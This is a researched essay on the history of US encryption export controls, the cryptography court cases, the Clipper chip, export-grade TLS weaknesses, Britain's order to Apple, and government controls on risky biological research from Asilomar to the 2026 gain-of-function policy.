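A cipher scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of bits (binary digits). Anyone who lacks the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed on quick export approval for mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977 for civilian agencies and which banks also used, had a 56-bit key.

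A 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work to find as a 40-bit key. The table gives the time needed to try every key, and a search takes half that time on average.

| Key length | Possible keys | At 1 million keys a second | At 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,280 years | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 million billion billion | 38 billion years | 426,000 years |

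In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle workstations to break a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days. Encryption within the 40-bit export limit therefore protected credit card numbers from casual snooping, but not from anyone with access to a university's computers.

For an agency that intercepts traffic in bulk, the ratio between the costs of breaking two key lengths matters more than the time needed for any single message. If opening a message encrypted with a 40-bit key costs a dollar, opening one with a 56-bit key the same way costs $65,536, so the agency has to choose its targets much more carefully.

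### The arguments over control

The government argued that encryption would hinder interception. In a sworn statement quoted by Fletcher, a State Department official said that encryption had always hidden military communications and could also hide those of terrorists and drug smugglers. The spread of encryption products would therefore "make it easier for foreign intelligence targets" to keep information from the United States. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, often cited Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and kept plans to blow up eleven airliners in encrypted files on a laptop. Investigators managed to decrypt the files, however, which weakened the example.

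Opponents replied that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Domestic criminals could also buy strong American encryption legally, so export controls gave the police little direct help. Companies that sold weak encryption abroad lost sales, and their foreign customers were less protected from thieves.

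The best answer to these objections is that most people, including most criminals, use whatever encryption comes with their phone or browser. A government that controls the default may therefore be able to intercept a great deal, even if a careful minority use something else. There is evidence that this worked for a time. Blaze, a cryptographer who worked at AT&T in the 1990s, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the threat of losing export sales was enough to discourage companies from building strong encryption into their products, just as engineers were laying the foundations of the web.

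### Zimmermann and PGP

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. He hurried because the Senate was considering a bill that urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages when the law allowed it. PGP soon appeared on the internet and spread abroad.

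The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993. MIT Press published the program's source code, the text programmers write and read, as a book in 1995. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why. The following year, volunteers in Europe scanned a newer version's printed code and turned it back into a working program without breaching the export rules.

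The investigation did not stop the spread of PGP, which was already in wide use. But it showed other programmers that publishing free software could mean three years under threat of prison, and Fletcher later cited Zimmermann's account as part of her evidence that the rules suppressed publication.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In February 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code for several ciphers. Within three weeks the department replied that it did not control the book's export. A week later Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. His appeals within the department lasted until June 1995.

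Karn then sued and lost. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protected the code as speech, but held that the government was regulating what the disk could do rather than the ideas on it, so he applied a weaker test than strict scrutiny. Karn argued that control was pointless because the code was already available abroad. Richey called this "a disagreement with the foreign policy judgment of the President" and declined to consider it. He thought the distinction between book and disk was rational because copying code out of a book takes time and effort.

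Richey took r in the expected-harm inequality, the share of the risk that the control removed, entirely on trust. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back after encryption moved to the Commerce list, and no appeal court ever ruled on Karn's free-speech claim.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that US export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense data into a short string that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. He wrote Snuffle, a program of under four printed pages that turned any such function into a cipher, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, a plain-English version of it, and his academic paper. It withdrew its claim over the paper only after he sued in February 1995.

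The case produced seven rulings, most of which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* summarises:

1. In April 1996 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal district judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the case and held that source code is speech.
2. In December 1996 she ruled that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government was already moving encryption to the Commerce list, so Bernstein amended his complaint.
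3. In August 1997 she ruled the same way on the Commerce rules and forbade the government to enforce them over Bernstein's program. She then suspended that order while the government appealed.
4. In May 1999 a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one.
5. On 30 September 1999 the full court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the May opinion in the same short order.
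6. In April 2000 the appeal court sent the case back without rehearing it, because the government had relaxed the rules.
7. In 2003 Patel dismissed the case because Bernstein no longer faced a real threat of enforcement.

People usually remember the withdrawn opinion of May 1999, written by Fletcher. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code as economists use graphs, to express ideas precisely. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine directly. She replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give officials power to license speech. She then applied the three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*. The Commerce rules failed because the president could hold an application indefinitely and courts could not review a refusal.

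Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought encryption code was mainly a tool. The "overwhelming majority of people" who obtain it, he reasoned, want to keep messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code. He thought Bernstein might still win as a scholar but should not be able to overturn the rules for everyone. Nelson was probably right about most users, and Snuffle was an unusual test case because it could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function. But his approach would have left each researcher to sue separately over rules that officials could apply as they pleased.

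Fletcher stressed that her decision was narrow. It covered a licensing scheme that applied directly to scientific expression and lacked safeguards, and she did not hold that all software is speech. On her reasoning, a faster scheme with clear criteria and a right to go to court might have been upheld.

When the case returned to Patel, the Justice Department's lawyer assured her that officials did not want an email from conference researchers "every time they change something in an algorithm". Patel dismissed the case partly because of such assurances. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) warned that he would return to court if officials changed their minds.

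Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled code. A district judge ruled in 1998 that the First Amendment did not protect such code because its function outweighed its expression. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

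Martin did not decide whether the licensing rules were lawful. He wrote that national security can outweigh protected speech, but the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them. Richey had not required such evidence. The court sent the case back for review of the amended rules.

These cases settled less than people often suppose. *Junger* binds federal courts in four states, where it establishes that source code is speech but not how much protection the code gets. No appeal court decision still in force holds that licensing encryption code is unconstitutional, and none of these rulings settled the status of object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that backed Bernstein, says the litigation helped establish that "code is speech", and it now relies on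 that principle to oppose export controls on AI models. The phrase accurately describes *Junger*, but it leaves open what the government may do about such speech.

### The Clipper chip

Export control was also a bargaining tool. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. The government feared that criminals would buy it, and the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. AT&T agreed to recall its original product and use the NSA's chip instead. The government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, at more than $1,000 each.

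Officials announced Clipper in April 1993. It relied on key escrow, a design in which a copy of an encryption key is held for the government's use. Companies could export products that contained the chip. Its cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, which made it about 16.8 million times harder to search than DES. From Blaze's account, a wiretap on a Clipper telephone would have worked as follows:

1. The two telephones agree on a session key, which encrypts that call alone.
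2. The chip sends a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. It contains the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with a permanent key unique to that chip (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from the other data to reveal tampering. The chip encrypts the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips share.
3. The chip at the other end examines the checksum. If it is wrong, the chip refuses to decrypt the call.
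4. Police with a warrant record the call, open the field with the family key and read the serial number.
5. Two separate agencies each hold one share of that chip's permanent key. Neither share is any use alone. The police combine the two, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

The weak point was step 3. The receiving chip didn't have the other chip's permanent key, so it couldn't check whether the encrypted session key in the field was genuine. It could only test the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a field of random digits would pass about once in 65,536 attempts.

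In 1994, using a sample card that the NSA had lent him, Blaze found that he could feed the card made-up fields until it accepted one. He then had the full strength of Skipjack, while the police got a useless field. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) replied that Clipper still met its basic objective and that companies could use it "on a strictly voluntary basis".

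The flaw was embarrassing but probably not fatal, because a criminal could defeat Clipper more easily by encrypting a message with another cipher before it reached the chip. Blaze himself thinks key escrow would have failed anyway. The database of keys would have been an irresistible target for spies, and Clipper required a special chip when software could encrypt messages almost for free. He adds that nobody could explain why criminals would choose a system the government had announced it could read. AT&T was the only company that produced a full product with the chip.

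Escrow was "voluntary", as NIST described it, only inside the United States. A company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad had to choose between escrow and an export licence it was unlikely to get. Officials kept using export licensing to put pressure on companies after Clipper failed. From 1997 they let companies export 56-bit products if the companies promised that within two years they would add "key recovery", a later name for much the same idea as escrow.

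### Why the controls ended in 2000

Congress had asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the national science academies, to examine encryption policy as a whole. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, even for law enforcement and national security. It recommended that no law restrict encryption inside the country, that products using DES be easy to export, and that the government try escrow on its own communications before pressing it on others. It favoured relaxing export controls gradually, without abolishing them.

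Thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances and heard the classified evidence. They reported that the public could debate the policy adequately without it. Their conclusion is a useful check on claims of secret proof like Admiral Inman's in 1980. The council also heard from vendors that were afraid to criticise the system and said they had "considerable incentive to suppress any public expression of dissatisfaction", a line that Fletcher quotes.

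In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation used a machine it had built for under $250,000 to find a 56-bit Data Encryption Standard key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the key after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. If a charity could do that, any serious foreign intelligence service could too, so the export limit on key length no longer reserved access for the NSA.

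By then the policy was losing support. More than 250 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. The government relaxed them for banks, insurers, health companies and online merchants in 1998 and 1999. It lost the *Bernstein* appeal in May 1999, and on 16 September it announced that it would lift most of the remaining controls.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere. Programmers could post open-source code online if they emailed the bureau its web address. Several controls remained:

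- Seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, among them Iran and North Korea, stayed off limits.
- Most products still needed a technical review before their first export, although a company could usually start selling to private customers 30 days after applying.
- Foreign governments could buy retail products freely but needed a licence for more specialised ones.
- Companies had to report some of their sales.

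The bureau gave commerce and privacy as reasons, alongside law enforcement and national security. It also promised to respond if the European Union relaxed its own export controls. That October, a second *Revisions to Encryption Items* dropped the 30-day wait for sales to the EU and eight other countries. The courts' contribution is hard to judge. The relaxations of 1998 came before the appeal ruling, which suggests that trade mattered more, but the new rules spared the government a rehearing it might have lost.

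### What the controls cost and what they protected

In the 1990s, secure websites had to work with both American browsers and the weaker export versions, so programmers built "export-grade" options into TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, and its predecessor. *What's in a Downgrade?* (2018) defines these options as using at most a 40-bit key to encrypt messages and a 512-bit key to set up the connection. The sizes of setup keys are not comparable with those in the table, because attackers can break setup keys much faster than by trying every key. After 2000 hardly anyone needed the weak options, but many servers continued to support them.

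In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit export-grade encryption, FREAK and Logjam. In both, an attacker sits between a browser and a website, for example by controlling a café's wireless network. When the browser requests strong encryption, the attacker changes the request to export grade. The website sends back weak parameters, and the browser accepts them without detecting the change. The attacker then breaks the 512-bit key and reads or alters everything that passes.

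FREAK depended on a programming error in browsers and other software, while Logjam used a flaw in the TLS protocol itself. When researchers announced FREAK in March, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would accept the weak keys. Logjam affected fewer sites. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found that 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular supported the export option Logjam needed. Most of these used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of computation on that prime, the team could break individual connections in minutes, which exposed about 7% of the top million sites.

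Email was more vulnerable. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) reports that more than a million mail servers still used 512-bit export parameters. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes an Australian state election in which the online voting page loaded code from an outside server that was vulnerable to both attacks. An attacker could have changed that code to interfere with votes. One of the researchers had helped to discover Logjam and knew of the danger during the election, but had to keep it secret until browser makers could fix it.

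Software makers share the blame, since they could have deleted the old options at any time after 2000. But the weak ciphers existed only because of the export rules, and nobody who defended those rules in 1992 considered the risk to an Australian election in 2015. In the expected-harm inequality, C has to include damage that continues after the restriction ends, because a weakness built into other people's software stays until somebody removes it, unlike a secrecy rule, which can lapse.

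The government's losses from relaxing the controls are much harder to measure. American courts have had to report since about 2000 how often encryption defeats a police wiretap. Blaze noted that police encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. He argued that they had adapted by targeting the computers at either end of a conversation, where messages are readable. Later figures partly weaken that argument. In 2019 the same annual report listed more than 400 wiretaps that encountered encryption, and police could not decipher most of them. The figures also omit wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected to hear nothing.

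Officials have sometimes overstated the problem. The FBI said that encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The NSA's losses from encryption are secret. The controls probably gave the agency several years in which most of the world's traffic was easy to read, a real benefit for intelligence, but they did not keep strong encryption from people who wanted it. Sherman (2026), discussing a US directive from that June in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

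### Britain's order to Apple

Governments kept asking for built-in access. The United States had required telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap since 1994, and in 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. It dropped the case after paying someone else to unlock the phone. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had penetrated several telephone companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. Although the FBI had complained about encrypted messaging for years, the officials advised people to use it.

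Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Early in 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received one concerning Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature encrypts most of a user's online backups with keys stored only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read those backups even under a court order. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain and brought a legal challenge.

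For almost two years the government refused to confirm that the order existed. It initially asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, to keep even Apple's lawsuit secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate" for access to Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, apparently limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026.

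In their judgment of 19 November 2026, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) also describe a letter from two members of the US Congress. According to the letter, Britain had allowed Apple to brief the American vice-president and attorney general about the matter, but its secret order forbade the company to discuss the details with Congress.

The tribunal ruled that the government could no longer keep the notice's existence secret. The judges thought that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew of it, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Warren had reasoned the other way about the library reports in the *Progressive* case. The tribunal did not publish the notice's contents or decide whether the notice was lawful, a question it expects to hear in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability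 notice* (2026) reports that users outside Britain could still turn the feature on in late November.

The government defends the notice by arguing that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car and that "the online world is no different", as the journalist Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The comparison is weak because a search warrant covers a particular home or car, while the notice affects every customer's encryption. The government argues more convincingly that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep an ability it already had. Apple introduced the feature only in 2022, and before then it could read most backups in response to a lawful demand. Investigators still need separate authority to obtain a particular person's data.

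Even so, the order's benefit is uncertain. A careful criminal can encrypt his files with other software before backing them up, as Clipper's critics pointed out in 1993. People who never think about encryption did not turn the feature on. The order therefore mostly affects those in between, including journalists and business people who wanted protection from hackers and chose Apple's because it was convenient.

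The tribunal will have to judge whether that is proportionate. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia could not require a messaging company to decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats, because doing so would weaken security for every user. British courts must take that ruling into account, though they need not follow it. Britain can point out that a senior judge must approve each notice, a safeguard the Russian law lacked. But a judge's approval does not reduce the number of people whose backups the notice leaves exposed.

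## Research pauses and funding conditions in biology

A virologist might now be able to build a germ that would kill more people than a hydrogen bomb, yet no American law makes a virus's genetic sequence secret from the moment it is created. Governments have mostly controlled dangerous biology through research pauses, conditions on research funding and permits for materials. Wolinetz (2024), a former official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the Senate that American oversight combines laws, regulations, policies and guidelines, and is arguably the most rigorous in the world.

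Officials have relied most on funding conditions. A university that accepts a grant from the NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, accepts rules about how its scientists work. If the scientists break those rules, the university can lose the money, but the breach is not in itself a crime. A laboratory that takes no federal money can usually ignore the conditions.

Permits for materials apply more widely than funding conditions. After a man with white-supremacist ties bought plague bacteria by mail in 1995, Congress began to regulate shipments of dangerous germs. Since 2002, American laboratories, whoever pays for their work, have had to register with the government if they hold any of several dozen listed germs and toxins. They also need approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed germ resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

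### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. A colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen published a simple gene-splicing method, known as recombinant DNA, that many laboratories could copy.

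In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities that they lacked in nature. The second would join genes from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories were a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which could not enforce the request. Boyer and Cohen signed, although they had as much to lose from a pause as anyone. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

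The pause lasted seven months. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to discuss what should replace it, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recount in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Ordinary laboratory practice would be enough for the safest experiments, while riskier ones would need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning genes from the deadliest germs.

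The NIH turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only local approval. The guidelines never became a general law and are still "a term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026). In August, the NIH proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards. It also promised to remove "red tape for low-risk research" (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

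Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose and then lift the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. He had a point. The organisers of the Asilomar conference admitted journalists and a few lawyers, but they kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The participants also had a career interest in minimising the risk they were estimating.

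In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped Harvard's riskier gene-splicing experiments for several months while a panel of local residents studied them. The panel recommended allowing the work with a few precautions beyond the NIH's. Its recommendation was close to what scientists had decided at Asilomar, which suggests that self-interest had not badly distorted their decision, though it does not make the procedure they used any fairer.

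Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the gene-splicing that worried Berg. Either the precautions worked or there was little danger to begin with. Scientists have done such work under much lighter rules for four decades, so the second explanation seems more likely. The pause was still reasonable given what scientists knew in 1974, and it delayed the work by only a few months.

### The bird flu papers

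By the end of 2011, doctors had confirmed H5N1 bird flu in about 580 people, nearly 60% of whom had died. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and virologists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily between people. Two laboratories used NIH money to test this in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, gave the H5N1 virus three mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, until it could spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, put a mutated gene from H5N1 into the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. His hybrid also spread through the air, but it killed none of the ferrets.

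In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. The board had never made such a request before and could not enforce it. The journals were willing to omit the details if the government found a way to give them to scientists who needed them. Nobody found a workable way to do this under export and public records laws, and Reagan's 1985 directive left officials few options between classifying research and allowing its publication.

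In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, which became a year-long moratorium, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full. The advisory board met again at the end of March, read revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had survived. Some members also thought that health officials could watch for the mutations in wild birds. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome.

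The Dutch government had a stronger power because it could control exports. H5N1 was on the European Union's list of exports with both civilian and military uses, and officials told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal would count as exporting controlled technology. He threatened to send it without a licence, then applied for one under protest and received it on 27 April 2012. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

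Fouchier's employer went to court over whether he had needed an export licence. The European rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but in September 2013 a court in Haarlem read these exemptions narrowly and ruled that he had needed one. An appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in July 2015, without deciding whether a scientific manuscript can require a licence.

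Requiring a licence for a manuscript is effectively a prior restraint. The Dutch used this power lightly, but they approved the paper four weeks after the American board had dropped its objection, so the case does not show whether they would have refused a paper that the Americans still wanted to cut.

The American government responded in February 2013 with new funding requirements for research on H5N1 and 14 other agents (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013). The next year it made universities screen their own projects or risk losing federal money. Officials had checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents and found that only a handful met the criteria for special attention (Medical Xpress, 2014).

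### The funding pause of 2014–2017

In the summer of 2014 the government's own laboratories had several accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed up to 75 of its staff to live anthrax, and it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus.

In October 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a germ better at causing disease (U.S. government, 2014). The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals through the respiratory route. Tests of natural viruses could still be funded unless they were likely to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt work "urgently necessary to protect the public health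 or national security". The government asked researchers not covered by the funding pause to stop such work voluntarily.

The definition was hard to apply. Viruses mutate constantly, and Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, told Scientific American that it was difficult to say how much deliberate mutation would count. Funding officers settled the question grant by grant. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were adapting the virus to mice so they could test drugs and vaccines.

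The pause had no fixed end date. It was to last until the government finished a new policy, which was planned to take less than a year but took three years and two months. In 2016 the advisory board reported that only a small share of gain-of-function studies raised serious concerns. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review procedure.

Under that procedure, a department committee reviewed proposals that could create a more dangerous pandemic germ before the NIH funded them. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the procedure's principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review, according to a summary of their article. Experts also asked in 2017 how journals should responsibly report the results of such research, a question that CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* lists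 as unanswered.

The committee reviewed only four projects before 2025. According to *Research Reviews*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), two flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted passed in 2018 with changes to their terms, and the committee rejected the riskiest parts of the other two, in 2019 and 2024. So few referrals might mean that scientists seldom propose such work, or that agencies seldom refer it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the department had not set a clear standard for deciding which proposals to refer.

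### From review to prohibition

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes it as narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public much about the risky projects it approved (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

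The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) stopped new applications within two days. In June the agency ended support for some projects abroad and began suspending others.

The order gave the White House 120 days to write a replacement. The deadline passed in September 2025 with nothing published, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared in July 2026. It bans federal money for research that meets two conditions:

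- The work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a germ more harmful or contagious, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one.
- The result could have "significant negative societal consequences".

Research that only might meet this definition can be funded after a new independent body reviews it, but the researchers must alter the experiment so that it stays outside the ban. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and its eligibility for life-science funding for up to five years.

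The ban is not absolute. Its drafters wrote that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but in a footnote they asked reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The ban also does not cover purely computational work, such as designing a virus with AI, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern.

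NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency wrote its own rules. Agencies had until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still listed the NIH projects as paused, and ASPR still promises details of the review body "at a later date". Some researchers have therefore waited about seventeen months under a suspension that was supposed to end at a four-month deadline.

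### The reach of a funding condition

Privately funded work is the most obvious gap in funding conditions. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta published its reconstruction of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered by mail. An American drug company had paid for the work, so no US grant condition applied. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus, and most of the mice they infected with the combined virus died. When the NIH asked why nobody had consulted it, the university said it had paid for the experiment itself.

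The 2026 policy partly closes this gap. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must check all their research in that field and report risky projects each year, whoever funds them. Institutions that take none need not comply, though a refusal "may affect future eligibility" for grants and contracts. A university hospital can hardly risk losing that eligibility, but a company funded by investors can. The drafters acknowledge in another footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would require a statute.

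American funding conditions can apply to laboratories abroad, as they did in Rotterdam, but they are difficult to enforce. In 2016 the NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, a New York group that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, continue experiments on altered bat coronaviruses on condition that it immediately report any virus that grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had not promptly reported a virus that made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. The NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic. American funding conditions do not apply to research that a foreign government pays for. In 2013 a Chinese team in Harbin reported hybrids of H5N1 and pandemic flu that spread through the air between guinea pigs.

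A funding condition is easy to lift and just as easy to impose. The NIH ended the 2014 pause with a short notice, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), whereas repealing the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act would take an act of Congress. The suspensions of 2025 needed no vote or hearing, and a scientist who loses a grant has a weaker legal claim than one who loses property. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled provisionally that challenges to NIH grant cancellations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money and seldom orders an agency to resume a project.

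Funding conditions in biology raise fewer free speech problems than encryption controls did. A virologist without a grant may still publish whatever she knows, and the state is limiting her experiments rather than her articles. The Supreme Court held in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) that the government may refuse to pay for speech it does not want to support. In 2013 it limited this power by ruling that the government could not make charities adopt a policy against prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS.

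Parts of the 2026 policy come closer to that limit. A researcher's safety plan, which becomes a term of the grant, can require her to warn a journal before she submits a paper and to manage how she shares information. Her university must avoid releasing anything that compromises national security, a phrase the policy does not define. ASPR's summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that the policy is not meant to impede publication. But a cautious university might read these terms as requiring it to clear papers with officials, which would bring back prepublication review through a contract.

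### Lost research and the remaining risk

Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better tuberculosis treatment, counted more than 40 NIH awards halted by the 2025 suspensions, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Another 172 awards were under consideration. Twelve of the tuberculosis projects fell under the clause on drug resistance. Most of the suspended work used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

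The group wants more tuberculosis research, so it has an interest in describing these projects as safe. But NIH reviewers had also judged nearly a dozen of them safe before a senior official put them back on the list. The agency replied that it had asked staff only to identify projects that might qualify, and that they had "inappropriately made an assessment" (OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*). This reply addresses the procedure but does not show that any tuberculosis project was dangerous.

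The two flu projects that passed review in 2018 lost more than four years to the pause. The researchers had to spend their money on other work from 2014, and the NIH did not release funds for the original experiments until 2019. By then the committee had decided that no safer method would answer the same questions as well. The review did, however, add conditions that may have made the research safer.

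It is much harder to judge whether the risk of a pandemic fell, because researchers disagree about how large it was. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated that each year of such flu research in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, and there have been too few accidents to show which is more accurate.

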